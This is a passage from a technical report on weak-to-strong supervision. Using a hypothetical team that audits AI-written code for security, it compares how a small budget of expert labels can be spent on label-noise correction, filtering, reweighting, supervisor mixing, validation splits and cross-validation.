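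Platt scaling, an older method, fits two numbers, a and b, and replaces z/T with az + b. Changing b moves the point at which the system raises an alarm, so it can change verdicts. More flexible methods need more labels. Histogram binning, for example, divides the classifier's probabilities into ranges and replaces every probability in a range with the share of gold examples in that range that are positive. With 200 labels spread evenly over ten ranges, each share would be based on 20 labels and could have a standard error of 11 percentage points.

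### A table of error rates

Moving the threshold matters most when the weak labels err more often in one direction than the other. Suppose half of the snippets are insecure, and the small model labels them as follows.

| | Labeled secure | Labeled insecure |
|---|---|---|
| Truly secure | 95% | 5% |
| Truly insecure | 55% | 45% |

The small model is right on 70% of snippets, as before. Now suppose that its misses are random, so that every insecure snippet has the same 45% chance of a correct label. If p is the true probability that a snippet is insecure, the chance that its weak label is "insecure" is

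0.05(1 − p) + 0.45p = 0.05 + 0.4p

A student that learns these chances perfectly gives even the most obviously insecure snippet a probability of only 45%. With the usual threshold of 50%, it would never flag a snippet. The right threshold is 25%, the value at p = 0.5.

A team can build the correction into training instead. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) describes two ways to do this using a known table of error rates. One of them, forward correction, converts the student's prediction into a prediction of the weak label, then compares that with the actual weak label. If the student gives a snippet an 80% chance of being insecure, the table implies a 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 37% chance that the weak label is "insecure". Training adjusts the student until the converted predictions match the weak labels, and the student's unconverted output then estimates the true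 label.

Backward correction instead multiplies the loss by the inverse of the table. In this example, a snippet labeled insecure gets a weight of 2.375 as an insecure example and −1.375 as a secure one. These weights give the correct loss on average, but large positive and negative weights can make training unstable.

In *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018) estimate the table from gold labels, a method called gold loss correction. They first train a network on the weak labels. They then average its predictions over the gold examples of each true class to get that class's row of the table. Finally, they train a new network on the weak and gold examples, applying forward correction only to the weak ones. The gold labels therefore also train the new network, although Hendrycks and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the table.

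Estimating a small table takes few labels. With 100 secure and 100 insecure gold snippets, counting the small model's mistakes would give the two error rates with standard errors of about 2 and 5 points, and a threshold of 25%, give or take 2.7 points. An error of that size would change the verdict only on snippets whose true probability of being insecure is between about 43% and 57%. But if only one snippet in ten is insecure, a random sample of 200 contains about 20 insecure snippets, and the standard error of the 45% figure for insecure snippets rises to 11 points.

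Even a large table may not need very precise estimates. On CIFAR-100 the table has 9,900 free entries, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated it from 2,500 gold images, 5% of the data. Replacing the estimate with the true table lowered the average error by only about 1 point. But they had created the wrong labels by switching each affected class to one other class, so most of the true entries were zero.

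Their most relevant test for the code team used a weak classifier to label CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes. Only 40% of the weak labels were right. The table gives the final network's accuracy in percent.

| Gold images | Gold training only | All labels, no correction | Gold loss correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 37.1 | 71.7 | 73.1 |
| 2,500 | 60.4 | 72.9 | 78.1 |
| 5,000 | 68.7 | 74.1 | 80.8 |

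With 500 gold images, the correction raised accuracy by only 1.4 points. The uncorrected network already classified 72% of images correctly, because the weak labels had been drawn at random from deliberately flattened probabilities and many of their errors cancelled out. The correction helped far more when the errors were systematic. In tests with 2,500 gold images, where the mislabeled images in each affected class were all given the same wrong label, it reduced the error on CIFAR-10 from about 53% to 7%, averaged over noise levels.

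Those tests suited the method because the chance of an error depended only on an image's true class. A real weak supervisor's errors also depend on other features of the input. Suppose that 45% of the insecure snippets call a notoriously unsafe function and the small model flags all of them, while the other 55% lack a length check and it flags none. The table of error rates is the same as before, but the student learns that snippets without a length check almost never get the label "insecure", and gives them a probability near zero. No sensible threshold will catch them, and forward correction won't either, because it assumes that every insecure snippet had the same chance of being missed.

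Hendrycks and colleagues say that their setup with a weak classifier exactly satisfies the assumption behind their estimate, because the classifier has no access to the true label. This makes the average error rates correct, but the correction also requires the rates to be the same for every example within a class, which the setup doesn't ensure.

With two classes, the code team can get much of the benefit by choosing the threshold that gives the best accuracy on its gold labels. This requires no assumption about how the errors arise. With ten or 77 classes, a single threshold can't do this, and a table of error rates is more useful.

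### Deciding which weak labels to trust

To deal with errors that vary within a class, a team has to judge weak labels one at a time. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, train a small network to do this. It takes the weak supervisor's hidden state (the internal numbers that the model computes just before it finishes its answer) and outputs the probability that the answer is correct. They then train the student only on the weak labels with the highest probabilities.

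The trust network needs gold labels, but in most of the experiments these came from a different dataset. To filter answers to several sets of multiple-choice questions, the network was trained on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions with known answers. For competition mathematics, it was trained on MATH, an easier and well-labeled set. Chess puzzles were the only case in which the training labels came from the same source as the puzzles it evaluated.

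Here is the accuracy in percent for the largest student in each of two model families, averaged over five sets of multiple-choice questions. All the training sets within a row were the same size.

| Weak supervisor and student | No training | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2, 1 billion and 13 billion parameters | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |

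Filtering made a large difference in the OLMo2 family. In the Qwen3 family, random weak labels brought the student within a point of gold training, so there was little left to gain. Across the eight combinations of supervisor and student, training on trusted labels was statistically indistinguishable from gold training in five, better in one and worse in two.

About 98% of the labels the filter kept on the multiple-choice questions were correct, compared with 69% on a harder set of mathematics problems. The filter worked less well when the format of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

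Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, instead test whether the student can already answer the question correctly. They have the student answer questions from a labeled dataset, mark its answers right or wrong, and train it to predict which questions it will get right. On the target task, the student trains on its own answer if the predicted probability that it is right is above 80%. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

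With a 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor and a 14-billion-parameter student, this raised PGR from 0.45 under plain weak training to 0.71 on science questions, from 0.18 to 0.41 on yes-or-no reading questions and from 0.21 to 0.45 on commonsense reading questions. Removing the predictor lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 2.5 points. The trusted labels in the main tests came from ARC, a set of science exam questions, but labels from two other datasets worked nearly as well.

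Outside the chess experiment, both studies took their trusted labels from other well-labeled datasets, so their results are little evidence of what 200 gold labels from the target task could do. The nearest equivalent for the code team would be public collections of known vulnerabilities. The team could train a trust classifier on those and keep its own 200 verdicts to check whether the classifier still works on its code. Training one on the 200 verdicts alone would be much harder. The hidden state of a small language model contains about a thousand numbers, so even the simplest linear classifier would have about five times as many weights as the team has verdicts.

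A filter can remove wrong labels but not correct them. If the small model labels every snippet that lacks a length check as secure, a perfect filter removes every such snippet that is actually insecure. The student is no longer taught the mistake, but it has to rely on its pretraining to recognise the missing check. The student's own labels can fill this gap if its confident predictions are correct.

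Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, give a theoretical reason for caution about having a strong model rewrite weak labels. In their setup, the strong model has to infer from the weak labels which of several concepts the task calls for. It usually leaves some probability on the wrong concepts, so the labels it rewrites using that inference keep an error that more weak labels do not remove. Training on the original weak labels also leaves an error in this setup. Somerstep and colleagues describe a procedure that would eventually remove it without gold labels from the target task, but say that the procedure may not be practical for real tasks.

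### Weighting every example

Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, use gold labels from the target task to decide how much each weak label should count. At every training step, their method

1. takes a batch of weakly labeled examples and a batch of gold ones
2. calculates how a small training step on each weak example would change the loss on the gold examples
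3. gives a weight of zero to any weak example that would raise the gold loss, and weights the others in proportion to how much they would lower it
4. updates the student using these weights.

The effect of each weak example depends on whether its gradient points in the same direction as the gradient on the gold examples. In symbols, the weight is

wᵢ ∝ max(0, g_gold · gᵢ)

where gᵢ is the gradient on weak example i and g_gold is the average gradient on the gold examples. If three snippets give products of 0.6, 0.2 and −0.4, their weights are 75%, 25% and 0. The calculation makes training take about three times as long.

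When a student keeps getting an example wrong, the label may be wrong, or the example may belong to a rare class that the student has yet to learn. Gold labels can distinguish these cases, but the training loss can't, because it is high in both. Ren and colleagues observe that methods for noisy labels favour examples with a low loss, while some methods for rare classes favour those with a high loss. The code team has both problems if few of its snippets are insecure, since a snippet with a high loss might be mislabeled or might be the only example of an unusual vulnerability.

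One of their tests resembles the case of a small model that often passes insecure code. They changed 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 to a single class and allowed 10 gold images per class, or 100 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for CIFAR-100. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gold labels only | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Weak labels only | 59.5 | 37.8 |
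| Weak labels with early stopping | 65.0 | 39.1 |
| Weak labels with early stopping, then gold labels | 85.2 | 55.2 |
| Reweighting | 86.7 | 59.3 |

Reweighting did best, but sequential training was only 1.5 points behind on CIFAR-10 and 4.1 behind on CIFAR-100. Most of the improvement over weak training came from using the gold labels to change the student, by either method. Reweighting also removed the need for early stopping, so the team would not have to use gold labels to find a stopping point.

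The method needed few gold labels. On CIFAR-10, reducing the gold set to a total of 15 images lowered accuracy by only about 2 points, and using more than 100 brought no further gain. Fine-tuning on the gold images was much worse with 15 but caught up at around 1,000, or 100 per class. Ren and colleagues conclude that the gold set acts "more like a regularizer" than a source of training data. It limits what the student can learn from wrong labels, and a few examples are enough for that.

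This also explains why fitting 50,000 weights doesn't require 50,000 gold labels. The weights all follow from one formula, and since none can be negative, the student can move only in directions that some combination of weak examples supports. That limits overfitting, but also what the student can learn from the gold labels. If no weak label marks a missing length check as insecure, reweighting can at most reduce the influence of the wrong labels. Fine-tuning on even a few specialist verdicts could teach the student this pattern directly.

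Some versions restrict the weights further. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) describes a method by Shu and colleagues that uses the gold set to learn one smooth function that maps an example's training loss to its weight. This requires fitting far fewer parameters than learning a separate weight for every example. However, if the function depends only on the loss, it must give the same weight to a mislabeled snippet and a rare vulnerability with equal losses.

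Other researchers have had less success with reweighting (L2R). When Hendrycks and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-100 with their own network and noise settings, its error averaged 70% across noise levels, compared with 54% for training without correction and 30% for gold loss correction. Their artificial noise suited gold loss correction, which is their own method, but that doesn't explain why reweighting did worse than training without correction. Reweighting seems to be sensitive to how it is set up. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, plain sequential training also matched or beat it.

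Those experiments used a pretrained language model, while Ren and colleagues appear to have trained their networks from scratch. A pretrained model learns more from each gold label, so fine-tuning probably catches up with reweighting well before 100 labels per class. On current evidence, reweighting is most useful with a few dozen gold labels, which may be enough to identify which weak labels to ignore but too few to train on safely.

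### Mixing several supervisors

A team with several weak supervisors can also use its gold labels to decide how much to rely on each. Li and Cai, who proved that unlabeled data cannot determine this, also calculate how many gold labels are needed. Their theory makes the tradeoff between bias and estimation error precise.

Suppose the code team has k + 1 weak supervisors, such as several small models and a rule-based scanner, and trains the student on a weighted mixture of their labels. The weights must sum to one, so k of them are free. In Li and Cai's setting, the student's predictions are linear in its training labels, so training one student on a mixture of labels gives the same result as training a student for each supervisor and mixing their predictions. The team can therefore train the k + 1 students once and find the weights by ordinary regression on the gold labels.

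Let σ² be the variance of the noise in the gold labels and R the squared error that remains with the best possible weights. With n gold labels, the expected error is

error with fitted weights = R + (σ² + R) × k/(n − k − 1)

When n is much larger than k and R is small, the last term is close to σ²k/n. Training on the gold labels alone has no such floor if the student is able to represent the true pattern, but it has to learn much more from the same labels. Li and Cai prove that its average error is at least

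error with gold training alone ≥ σ² × d/n

where d is the effective dimension of the target, roughly the number of separate patterns that n labels can distinguish from noise. The bound holds for every method that uses only the gold labels, however well tuned. Setting R + σ²k/n equal to σ²d/n gives the crossover point:

n = σ²(d − k)/R

With σ² = 1, d = 200, k = 4 and R = 0.1, the crossover is at 196/0.1 = 1,960 gold labels. If better supervisors halved R to 0.05, it would move to 3,920. As long as k is much smaller than d, the crossover depends far more on the quality of the best mixture and the complexity of the task than on the number of supervisors, k.

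The formula makes d look like a fixed number, but it grows with n. If λⱼ measures how much the target typically varies along pattern j, then

d = Σ λⱼ/(λⱼ + σ²/n)

A pattern adds almost nothing to d when λⱼ is much smaller than σ²/n, and almost 1 when λⱼ is much larger. Suppose the student can represent 250 patterns, each with λⱼ = 0.002. A model that always predicts zero then has an error of 0.5, and the best mixture of supervisors removes four fifths of that error.

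| Gold labels | Effective dimension, d | Error with four fitted weights | Lowest possible average error with gold training alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23 | 0.198 | 0.455 |
| 200 | 71 | 0.123 | 0.357 |
| 1,000 | 167 | 0.104 | 0.167 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.102 | 0.100 |
| 5,000 | 227 | 0.101 | 0.045 |

The fitted weights are nearly as good as they will get after a few hundred labels, while gold training improves slowly at first but keeps improving. To use the crossover formula properly, the team would have to use the value of d near the crossover, about 200 here, rather than its value at the current budget, 71. With d = 71, the formula would put the crossover at 670 labels, where the fitted weights are still well ahead. The true crossover may also be later than the formula suggests, because the calculation compares the exact error of the fitted weights with the lowest error gold training could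 have.

Picking a single supervisor can take even fewer expert labels. When the best choice is one supervisor and the weights can't be negative, the number of labels needed to find it grows with the logarithm of the number of supervisors, much as it does when choosing between finished classifiers. When the best mixture uses all the supervisors, the number of labels needed grows in proportion to how many there are. In Li and Cai's simulations, going from 2 to 512 supervisors increased the labels needed about 14-fold in the first case and about 500-fold in the second.

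The theory also shows how a random gold set can miss rare cases. If a vulnerability appears in 0.5% of snippets, there is a 37% chance that 200 random snippets contain no example of it. When that happens and only one supervisor can recognise the vulnerability, the team can't see from the gold labels what that supervisor adds, and buying more weak labels doesn't help.

These results are much further from practice than the experiments on images and text. They cover squared error, not classification accuracy, and apply only to linear students, such as a final layer trained on top of a frozen network. The exact formulas assume normally distributed features and evenly spread noise, and Li and Cai tested them only on synthetic data. The results also don't cover penalised regression, which could fit many weights with fewer labels.

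The team must also fix the learning rate, the stopping point and other hyperparameters without looking at the labels. If it tunes them separately for each mixture, the student is no longer linear in its labels. This requirement rules out using gold labels to decide when to stop training, which was one of their main uses in the experiments on weak supervision. The team also can't calculate its own crossover directly, because R depends on the true answers.

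The theory's most important omission for the code team is a hybrid that chooses the weights and then trains the resulting student on the gold labels. The floor R applies only if the gold labels serve solely to set the weights. Further training could correct mistakes that all the supervisors share, so a hybrid might continue to outperform training on gold labels alone well beyond 1,960 labels. A team can therefore use Li and Cai's crossover to judge when fitting weights is no longer enough, but not when the weak labels have stopped being useful.

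## Can one budget, or one set of labels, serve both purposes?

The code team can train on some of its 200 verdicts and select with the rest, or it can use all of them for both purposes in turn. Mallen and Belrose studied a version of the first arrangement, looking for the best way to divide one budget between weak and gold labels.

### One budget for weak and gold labels

Their tasks are yes-or-no versions of standard language tests, such as judging whether an answer to a question about a social situation is right. The weak supervisor is a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student is Llama 3 with 8 billion. A gold label costs $1 and a weak one $0.10. These prices are in an imaginary currency, since real expert labels may cost far more.

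Training is sequential, and each stage keeps the checkpoint with the highest AUC on its own validation set. The stopping point therefore depends on weak labels in the weak stage and on gold labels only in the gold stage.

The table shows the best result at each budget, averaged over three commonsense tasks. The label counts are approximate and assume that each mix used up its budget.

| Budget | Weak share of labels | Weak labels | Gold labels | Accuracy |
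|---|---|---|---|---|
| $65 | 100% | 650 | 0 | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 1,200 | 135 | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 420 | 980 | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 0 | 4,097 | 87% |

The shares refer to the number of labels, not to money. At $1,025, weak labels made up 30% of all labels but took only about 4% of the budget.

Mallen and Belrose describe three regimes. In the quantity-dominant regime, the budget is too small to finish training the student with either kind of label, and the student learns more from ten weak labels than from one gold label. In the mixed regime, the buyer can afford so many weak labels that more would add little, but not enough gold labels to train on those alone, so buying both works best. In the quality-dominant regime, the buyer can afford enough gold labels to finish training and has no reason to buy weak ones. Averaged over five tasks, the best choice was only weak labels up to $64,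 a mixture at $256 and $512, and only gold labels from $1,024.

These boundaries depend on the price and quality of the weak labels. When a weak label cost $0.50, the best accuracy from the same two-stage training on a $257 budget fell from 77% to 63%, and on a $1,025 budget it was best to buy only gold labels. When a larger, 4-billion-parameter model supplied the weak labels, the mixed regime became less pronounced, because weak labels alone raised the student's accuracy more.

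The code team already has its weak labels, so the closest match is the experiment in which a weak label cost $0.01. A student trained with the confidence term reached 75% for $65, which buys up to 6,500 weak labels. With $257, it reached 76% on roughly 2,100 weak labels and 240 gold ones. With $1,025, it reached 82% on roughly 8,500 weak labels and 940 gold ones. A couple of hundred gold labels therefore made little difference on these tasks, and a clear gain took several hundred more. This is much less encouraging than the large gains that Zhang and colleagues found with 50 gold labels per class. Their tasks were probably easier for the student, and some of the gold labels in the budget study were used for validation.

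Larger students seem to need fewer gold labels. Mallen and Belrose tested this on MMLU exam questions, with weak labels that were right 70% of the time. Training with 256 or 1,024 gold labels did not reliably elicit the 8-billion-parameter Llama's knowledge, but it elicited most of the 70-billion-parameter version's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with as few as ten gold labels, the fewest OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts. It never left the quality-dominant regime, so weak labels did not help. Mallen and Belrose call their evidence on scale weak. GPT-4o-mini's earlier training may have made exam questions unusually easy for it, and OpenAI's service may train models more efficiently than their own setup.

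They also tried spending the gold labels on the examples where the weakly trained student was least confident. At $257, this gave 79% instead of 77%. But labels chosen this way are poor for selection because they aren't a random sample. If the code team had its specialists audit the snippets where one student was least confident, that student would score badly on them and could lose to a worse candidate that has difficulty with other snippets. A team that buys its training labels this way needs a separate random sample for choosing between candidates.

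### Labels missing from the budget

The budget covers only the labels that the student uses. Mallen and Belrose first trained the small model that produced the weak labels on 8,000 gold labels for each task. At $1 each, those gold labels would cost nearly twice the largest budget in the table. Spread over the 58,500 or fewer examples that the small model labeled, they would add at least about 14 cents per weak label, more than the ten-cent price itself. A team has this expense if it must train its own weak supervisor on expert labels, rather than getting weak labels from non-experts or an existing model.

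Mallen and Belrose also chose their learning rates with gold labels from two other datasets, one of Amazon reviews and one of yes-or-no reading questions. Both datasets are public, so the labels were free. The code team could use them for free too, if the best learning rate carries over to security audits. If the team's specialists had to label a similar task as well, those labels would come out of the budget.

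*True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* gives a rough idea of what such tuning is worth. It tested ADAPET, a method for fine-tuning a language model on a handful of examples, with 16 settings that combined four stopping points with four values of another hyperparameter. Over eight language tasks, the average setting scored 73.9, the best 77.2 and the worst 69.4, so perfect tuning would gain about 3 points over a random choice. In the budget study, spending $1,025 instead of $257 bought about 850 more gold labels and raised accuracy by 5 points. Free tuning on another task could therefore be worth as much as several hundred gold labels. Tuning the learning rate may be worth even more, because a bad learning rate can do more damage than a bad stopping point.

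### What share to hold back

The simplest way to use one set of gold labels for both purposes is to split it once, training on one part and selecting with the other. In the 1990s, several researchers calculated the best split for models that train only on correct or randomly corrupted labels, with no separate supply of weak labels.

Kearns (1996), in *A Bound on the Error of Cross Validation*, approximates the error of the selected model as

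error ≈ a(d) + √(d/((1 − γ)N)) + √(log N/(γN))

where N is the total number of labels, γ is the share held back, d is the number of parameters in the selected model and a(d) is the lowest error that any model of that size could have. The middle term is the cost of training on fewer labels, and the last term is the cost of selecting with few. As γ grows, the middle term rises and the last one falls. Complex patterns need models with many parameters, which makes the middle term larger, so the best share to hold back is smaller.

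Kearns tested this on an artificial task with 5,000 examples, 30% of which had flipped labels. The true pattern divided a line into equal segments with alternating labels. Holding back anything from 10% to 50% of the examples worked almost equally well with 10 segments, but 50% was clearly too much with 100. Holding back about 10% was close to the best choice throughout.

Ten percent of 5,000 labels is 500, but ten percent of the code team's 200 is only 20. If two classifiers differ by 2 points in accuracy and disagree on 10% of snippets, the better one would score higher about 92% of the time with 500 labels and about 61% of the time with 20. Ten percent could still be the team's best compromise, even though the resulting choice would be only slightly more reliable than a coin toss.

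Amari, Murata and colleagues (1997), in *Asymptotic Statistical Theory of Overtraining and Cross-Validation*, report that Guyon and Kearns both found that the best share to hold back is inversely proportional to the square root of the model's VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples that a type of model can label in every possible way, so it measures the model's flexibility. If the VC dimension quadruples, the best share halves.

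Amari and colleagues found the same kind of rule for early stopping. Their shorter conference paper, *Statistical Theory of Overtraining*, gives the average excess error of a network with P parameters as

excess error = (2P − 1)/(4(1 − γ)N) + 1/(4γN)

The first term comes from training and the second from choosing the stopping point. Choosing the stopping point needs far fewer labels because it only selects one point along the path that training takes, whereas training has to fit P parameters. The total is smallest when the fraction of labels held back, γ, is about 1/√(2P). This is about 7% for a network with 100 parameters, and simulations with 108 parameters gave the same figure. With more than 30 examples per parameter, training on every label without stopping early worked better. With fewer examples, early stopping improved the network a great deal.

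This formula doesn't work for the code team. With 8 billion parameters, the team would hold back about a six-hundredth of one label out of 200. The formula assumes many more examples than parameters, correct labels and a network that can represent the true pattern exactly. Amari and colleagues warn against a simple split when there are fewer examples than parameters, because it takes valuable information away from a set that is already too small. They recommend cross-validation or regularization instead. Regularization restrains training directly, for example by penalizing large weights, so it has less need of a validation set.

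Kearns, Mansour and colleagues show that holding labels back does much harm only if the model's accuracy would jump between the smaller training set and the full one. The code team could see such a jump if the labels it holds back include the only examples of a rare vulnerability. They also prove that complexity penalties cannot fully replace held-out labels. For any rule that chooses a model by its training error plus a penalty for complexity, there are two kinds of problem where the rule does badly on at least one, while selecting with held-out labels does well on both.

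Recent work has moved away from fixed ratios. McAlinn and Takanashi (2025), in *Optimal Hold-Out Size in Cross-Validation*, show that for symmetric noise, the variance of a model's measured error is

variance = 4σ²b/m

where m is the number of held-out examples, σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels and b is the model's average squared distance from the truth. They add this variance to the model's expected error and choose the m that makes the total smallest. Since σ² is unknown, researchers have to supply their own estimate. Anyone who uses a conventional 80/20 split is therefore making an assumption about how noisy the data are, usually without realising it. In tests with linear regression and random forests, a method that combines many decision trees, the best size depended on both the data and the model.

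For yes-or-no labels, the exact formula becomes an upper bound with 16 in place of 4. The code team could roughly estimate the noise by having two specialists audit the same snippets, though this would use some of its budget. The method is also designed to measure one model well, whereas the team wants to know which of several is best. According to *Test Set Sizing for Regularized Models* (2025), earlier work on dividing a fixed set of labels did not cover models with explicit regularization. None of this work covers a student already trained on 50,000 weak labels.

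With fewer than 100 gold labels, a single split leaves too few on at least one side. If the team has 60 and holds back a third, it might have ten secure and ten insecure snippets for validation. A true AUC of 0.8 would then have a standard error of about 0.10. Mallen and Belrose stop training after four consecutive checks without an AUC improvement of at least 0.01. Neighbouring checkpoints share many of their errors, so comparing them is less noisy than estimating either one's AUC, but changes of 0.01 would still be mostly due to chance. Holding back a larger share may not help. Lin and colleagues found that holding back half of the labels helped on only two of their six datasets.

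### Cross-validating and retraining on everything

In cross-validation, every gold label takes a turn at both jobs. For the code team, it would work like this:

1. Train a student on the weak labels, and divide the 200 gold labels into five parts of 40.
2. For each configuration of the gold stage, continue training the student on four parts and score it on the remaining one. Repeat this until each part has served once for scoring.
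3. Average the five scores and choose the configuration with the highest average.
4. Retrain with that configuration on all 200 labels.

The team scores each configuration on all 200 snippets and still trains the final model on all of them. This takes more computation, since twenty configurations need 100 runs of the gold stage plus a final one. The weak stage doesn't have to be repeated for each part, because it uses no gold labels.

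The scores describe models trained on 160 labels, while the final model trains on 200. This matters only if the configurations rank differently at the two sizes. Bornschein and colleagues found that rankings of image networks held up across much larger differences in size, but they chose a new learning rate for every network at every size. Their results therefore suggest that a choice of network carries over to a larger training set, but not that a learning rate does. A stopping point doesn't carry over exactly, since the same number of passes takes 25% more steps with 200 labels than with 160.

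A bigger drawback is that retraining produces a new model that the team has never scored, and even a good configuration can produce a bad model with a bad seed. The team could avoid this by keeping the five models it has already trained with the winning configuration and combining their predictions by vote.

*True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* gives the clearest evidence that cross-validation does badly with very few labels. One set of experiments, on nine language models, used the same five labeled examples in the prompt and to choose between prompts. On 41 fact-retrieval tasks, the chosen prompts closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. For the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, the chosen prompt was the best one 21% of the time, compared with 9% by chance. For smaller models, the chosen prompt beat the average one only about 56% of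 the time. Neither increasing the number of labels to 40 nor using more computation clearly helped.

Cross-validation did no better at choosing hyperparameters. With 32 labels, the ADAPET settings it chose scored 73.0 on average, slightly below the 73.9 of a random choice. The difference is small compared with the variation between training sets, so cross-validation may not have done harm, but there was no sign that it helped. A related method, which trains on the first part of the labels, tests on the next part, and then adds that part to the training set, chose settings that scored 73.4.

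In a preliminary follow-up, cross-validation needed much larger sets of labels to beat a random choice. Two of the tasks took more than 2,000 to 3,000 labels, and a third showed no benefit with as many as 9,000. Comparing finished classifiers takes only a few dozen or a few hundred. The difference is probably due to the retraining that cross-validation involves, as the study also suggests. It adds that a single split may work better when there is more data, since the team can then keep the model that scored well.

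The code team's situation is somewhat better than these experiments suggest. Its student has already learned from 50,000 weak labels, which may make the gold stage more stable. But with fewer than 100 gold labels, cross-validation over similar settings is unlikely to be worth the effort. It is more useful for choosing between very different options, such as whether to run the gold stage at all.

### Selecting first and training afterwards

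The team can also use all 200 labels to select among its weakly trained students and then train the winner on the same 200. Zhu and colleagues used their gold labels this way. The method requires no extra labels, and the comparison is sound because none of the students has trained on the gold labels yet. Selection also uses so little of the information in the labels that the winner can still learn nearly all of it in training.

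The reverse order doesn't work, because every candidate may have memorised the labels during the gold stage. For the same reason, the main weakness of selecting first is that the team has no labels left to monitor the gold stage. It has to fix the learning rate and the number of steps in advance. It could use the two-copy rule of Vardasbi and colleagues to decide when to stop training, but they did not test it on a short gold stage after weak training.

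The student that scores best before the gold stage may also not be the best one after it. One student might score higher because its training stopped at a better point, while another has learned more useful features but needs a few gold labels to make use of them. Selecting the higher-scoring student then improves the final model less than the scores suggest.

With fewer than 100 labels, the greater danger is that the gold stage makes the student worse without anyone noticing. A team that trains on every label cannot detect a loss like the 4 points that Zhang and colleagues saw on news topics. A team with 80 labels could train on 50 and use the other 30 to compare the student before and after the gold stage, which would reveal a large loss but not one of 4 points.

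### Borrowing a recipe from a similar task

A team that chooses its whole recipe in advance can put every gold label into training. The code team could rehearse on a public collection of known vulnerabilities:

1. Have the small model label the public snippets, just as it labeled the team's own.
2. Give the large model 50,000 of those weak labels and 200 of the correct ones, and try different settings for both stages.
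3. Measure the results on the remaining public labels, of which there may be thousands.
4. Apply the best recipe unchanged to the team's own code.

The rehearsal should use the same student, because the right learning rate depends heavily on the model. Mallen and Belrose settled on rates ranging from 0.0005 for the model with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.00004 for the one with 70 billion. The right rate appears to depend less on the task. EleutherAI used the same rates for the same pair of models on all 25 of its datasets, and the students still outperformed their supervisors, so the rates were good enough, though they may not have been the best for each dataset.

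Rules for how long to train can also be reused from one setting to another, without any validation labels. In their experiments with larger models, Mallen and Belrose replaced early stopping with a rule based on the number of examples, copying OpenAI's service as closely as they could. With 30 to 1,023 examples, they made three passes through the data, one example at a time. With fewer than 30, they made enough passes to reach about 100 training steps.

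Borrowed recipes are hard to compare fairly with other methods. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* treats learning from other datasets as a separate problem setting and recommends counting every validation example toward the total number of examples a method uses. It also warns against reusing configurations that others tuned on the same benchmark, because the benchmark's labels would then indirectly influence the result. This matters less to the code team, which wants a good classifier and may use any information it can get for free.

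The risk is that the rehearsal differs too much from the real task. Public vulnerabilities, for example, may be easier to spot than those in new AI-written code. The small model would then make fewer mistakes in the rehearsal, and a weak stage short enough to be safe there could be too long for the team's own snippets. If every gold label goes into training, the team will have none left to detect this. A borrowed recipe is still probably the best choice with fewer than 100 labels, because a random sensible setting did as well as cross-validation in the few-shot experiments, and a rehearsed setting should do better than a random one.

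### An illustration with 300 gold labels

Suppose the specialists audit another 100 snippets, which gives the code team 300 verdicts. The team sets aside 100 for the final test and has 200 left to improve its classifier. The numbers in this example are invented.

Assume that with an average recipe, n gold labels in the gold stage bring accuracy to

accuracy = 88 − 9/√(1 + n/50)

in percent. This gives 79% with no gold labels and 84.0% with 200. Assume too that the team has ten recipes for the gold stage, that their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and that any two of the resulting classifiers disagree on 10% of snippets.

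| Scheme | Labels for training | Labels for selection | Runs of the gold stage | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split once | 160 | 40 | 10 | 84.5% |
| Cross-validate, then retrain | 200 | the same 200 | 51 | 84.9 to 85.6% |
| Select a student, then train it | 200 | the same 200 | 1 | 84.8% |
| Borrow a recipe | 200 | 0 | 1 | 84.0% if average, 85.5% if good |

With a single split, the exact share of labels held back hardly matters, much as Kearns found for simple patterns. Holding back anywhere from 20 to 50 labels gives an accuracy within 0.1 points of the best, though holding back 100 would lower it to 84.1%.

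Cross-validation reaches 85.6% if all of the variance between runs comes from the recipes. If half of it comes from random seeds, cross-validation's advantage over the single split shrinks to 0.4 points, because the team gives up a model with a known score and retrains with a new seed. Even 0.4 points may be optimistic, given how badly cross-validation did in the few-shot experiments.

The figure for selecting first assumes that the choice is among ten weakly trained students with the same spread, and that half of the winner's lead remains after the gold stage. The good borrowed recipe is one standard deviation better than average. A recipe one standard deviation worse than average would give 82.5%.

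The team could not use the final test to identify the best scheme, because an accuracy of 84% on 100 labels has a standard error of 3.7 points, while the expected results in the table differ by at most 1.6 points. The test is still worth having, because adding its 100 labels to the training set would improve an average recipe by only 0.6 points and leave the team with no independent measure of whether its classifier is safe to use.

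The team could get a more precise measure from nested cross-validation, which uses all 300 labels for testing as well as training. It would divide the labels into five parts, run the entire procedure, including the inner cross-validation, on four of them, and test the resulting model on the fifth. After each part had been used for testing once, the standard error would fall to about 2.1 points. This would take about 300 runs of the gold stage instead of 51, and the score would measure models trained on 240 labels rather than the final model, which is trained on 300.

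The team could also combine the schemes by borrowing the learning rate and the length of the gold stage from its rehearsal, using its 200 verdicts to choose among a few very different weakly trained students, and then training the chosen student on the same verdicts. This gives the 84.8% in the table if the borrowed recipe is average, and about 86.3% if it is one standard deviation better. Apart from the rehearsal, it takes only one run of the gold stage.

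## How should a sandwiching experiment spend its expert labels?

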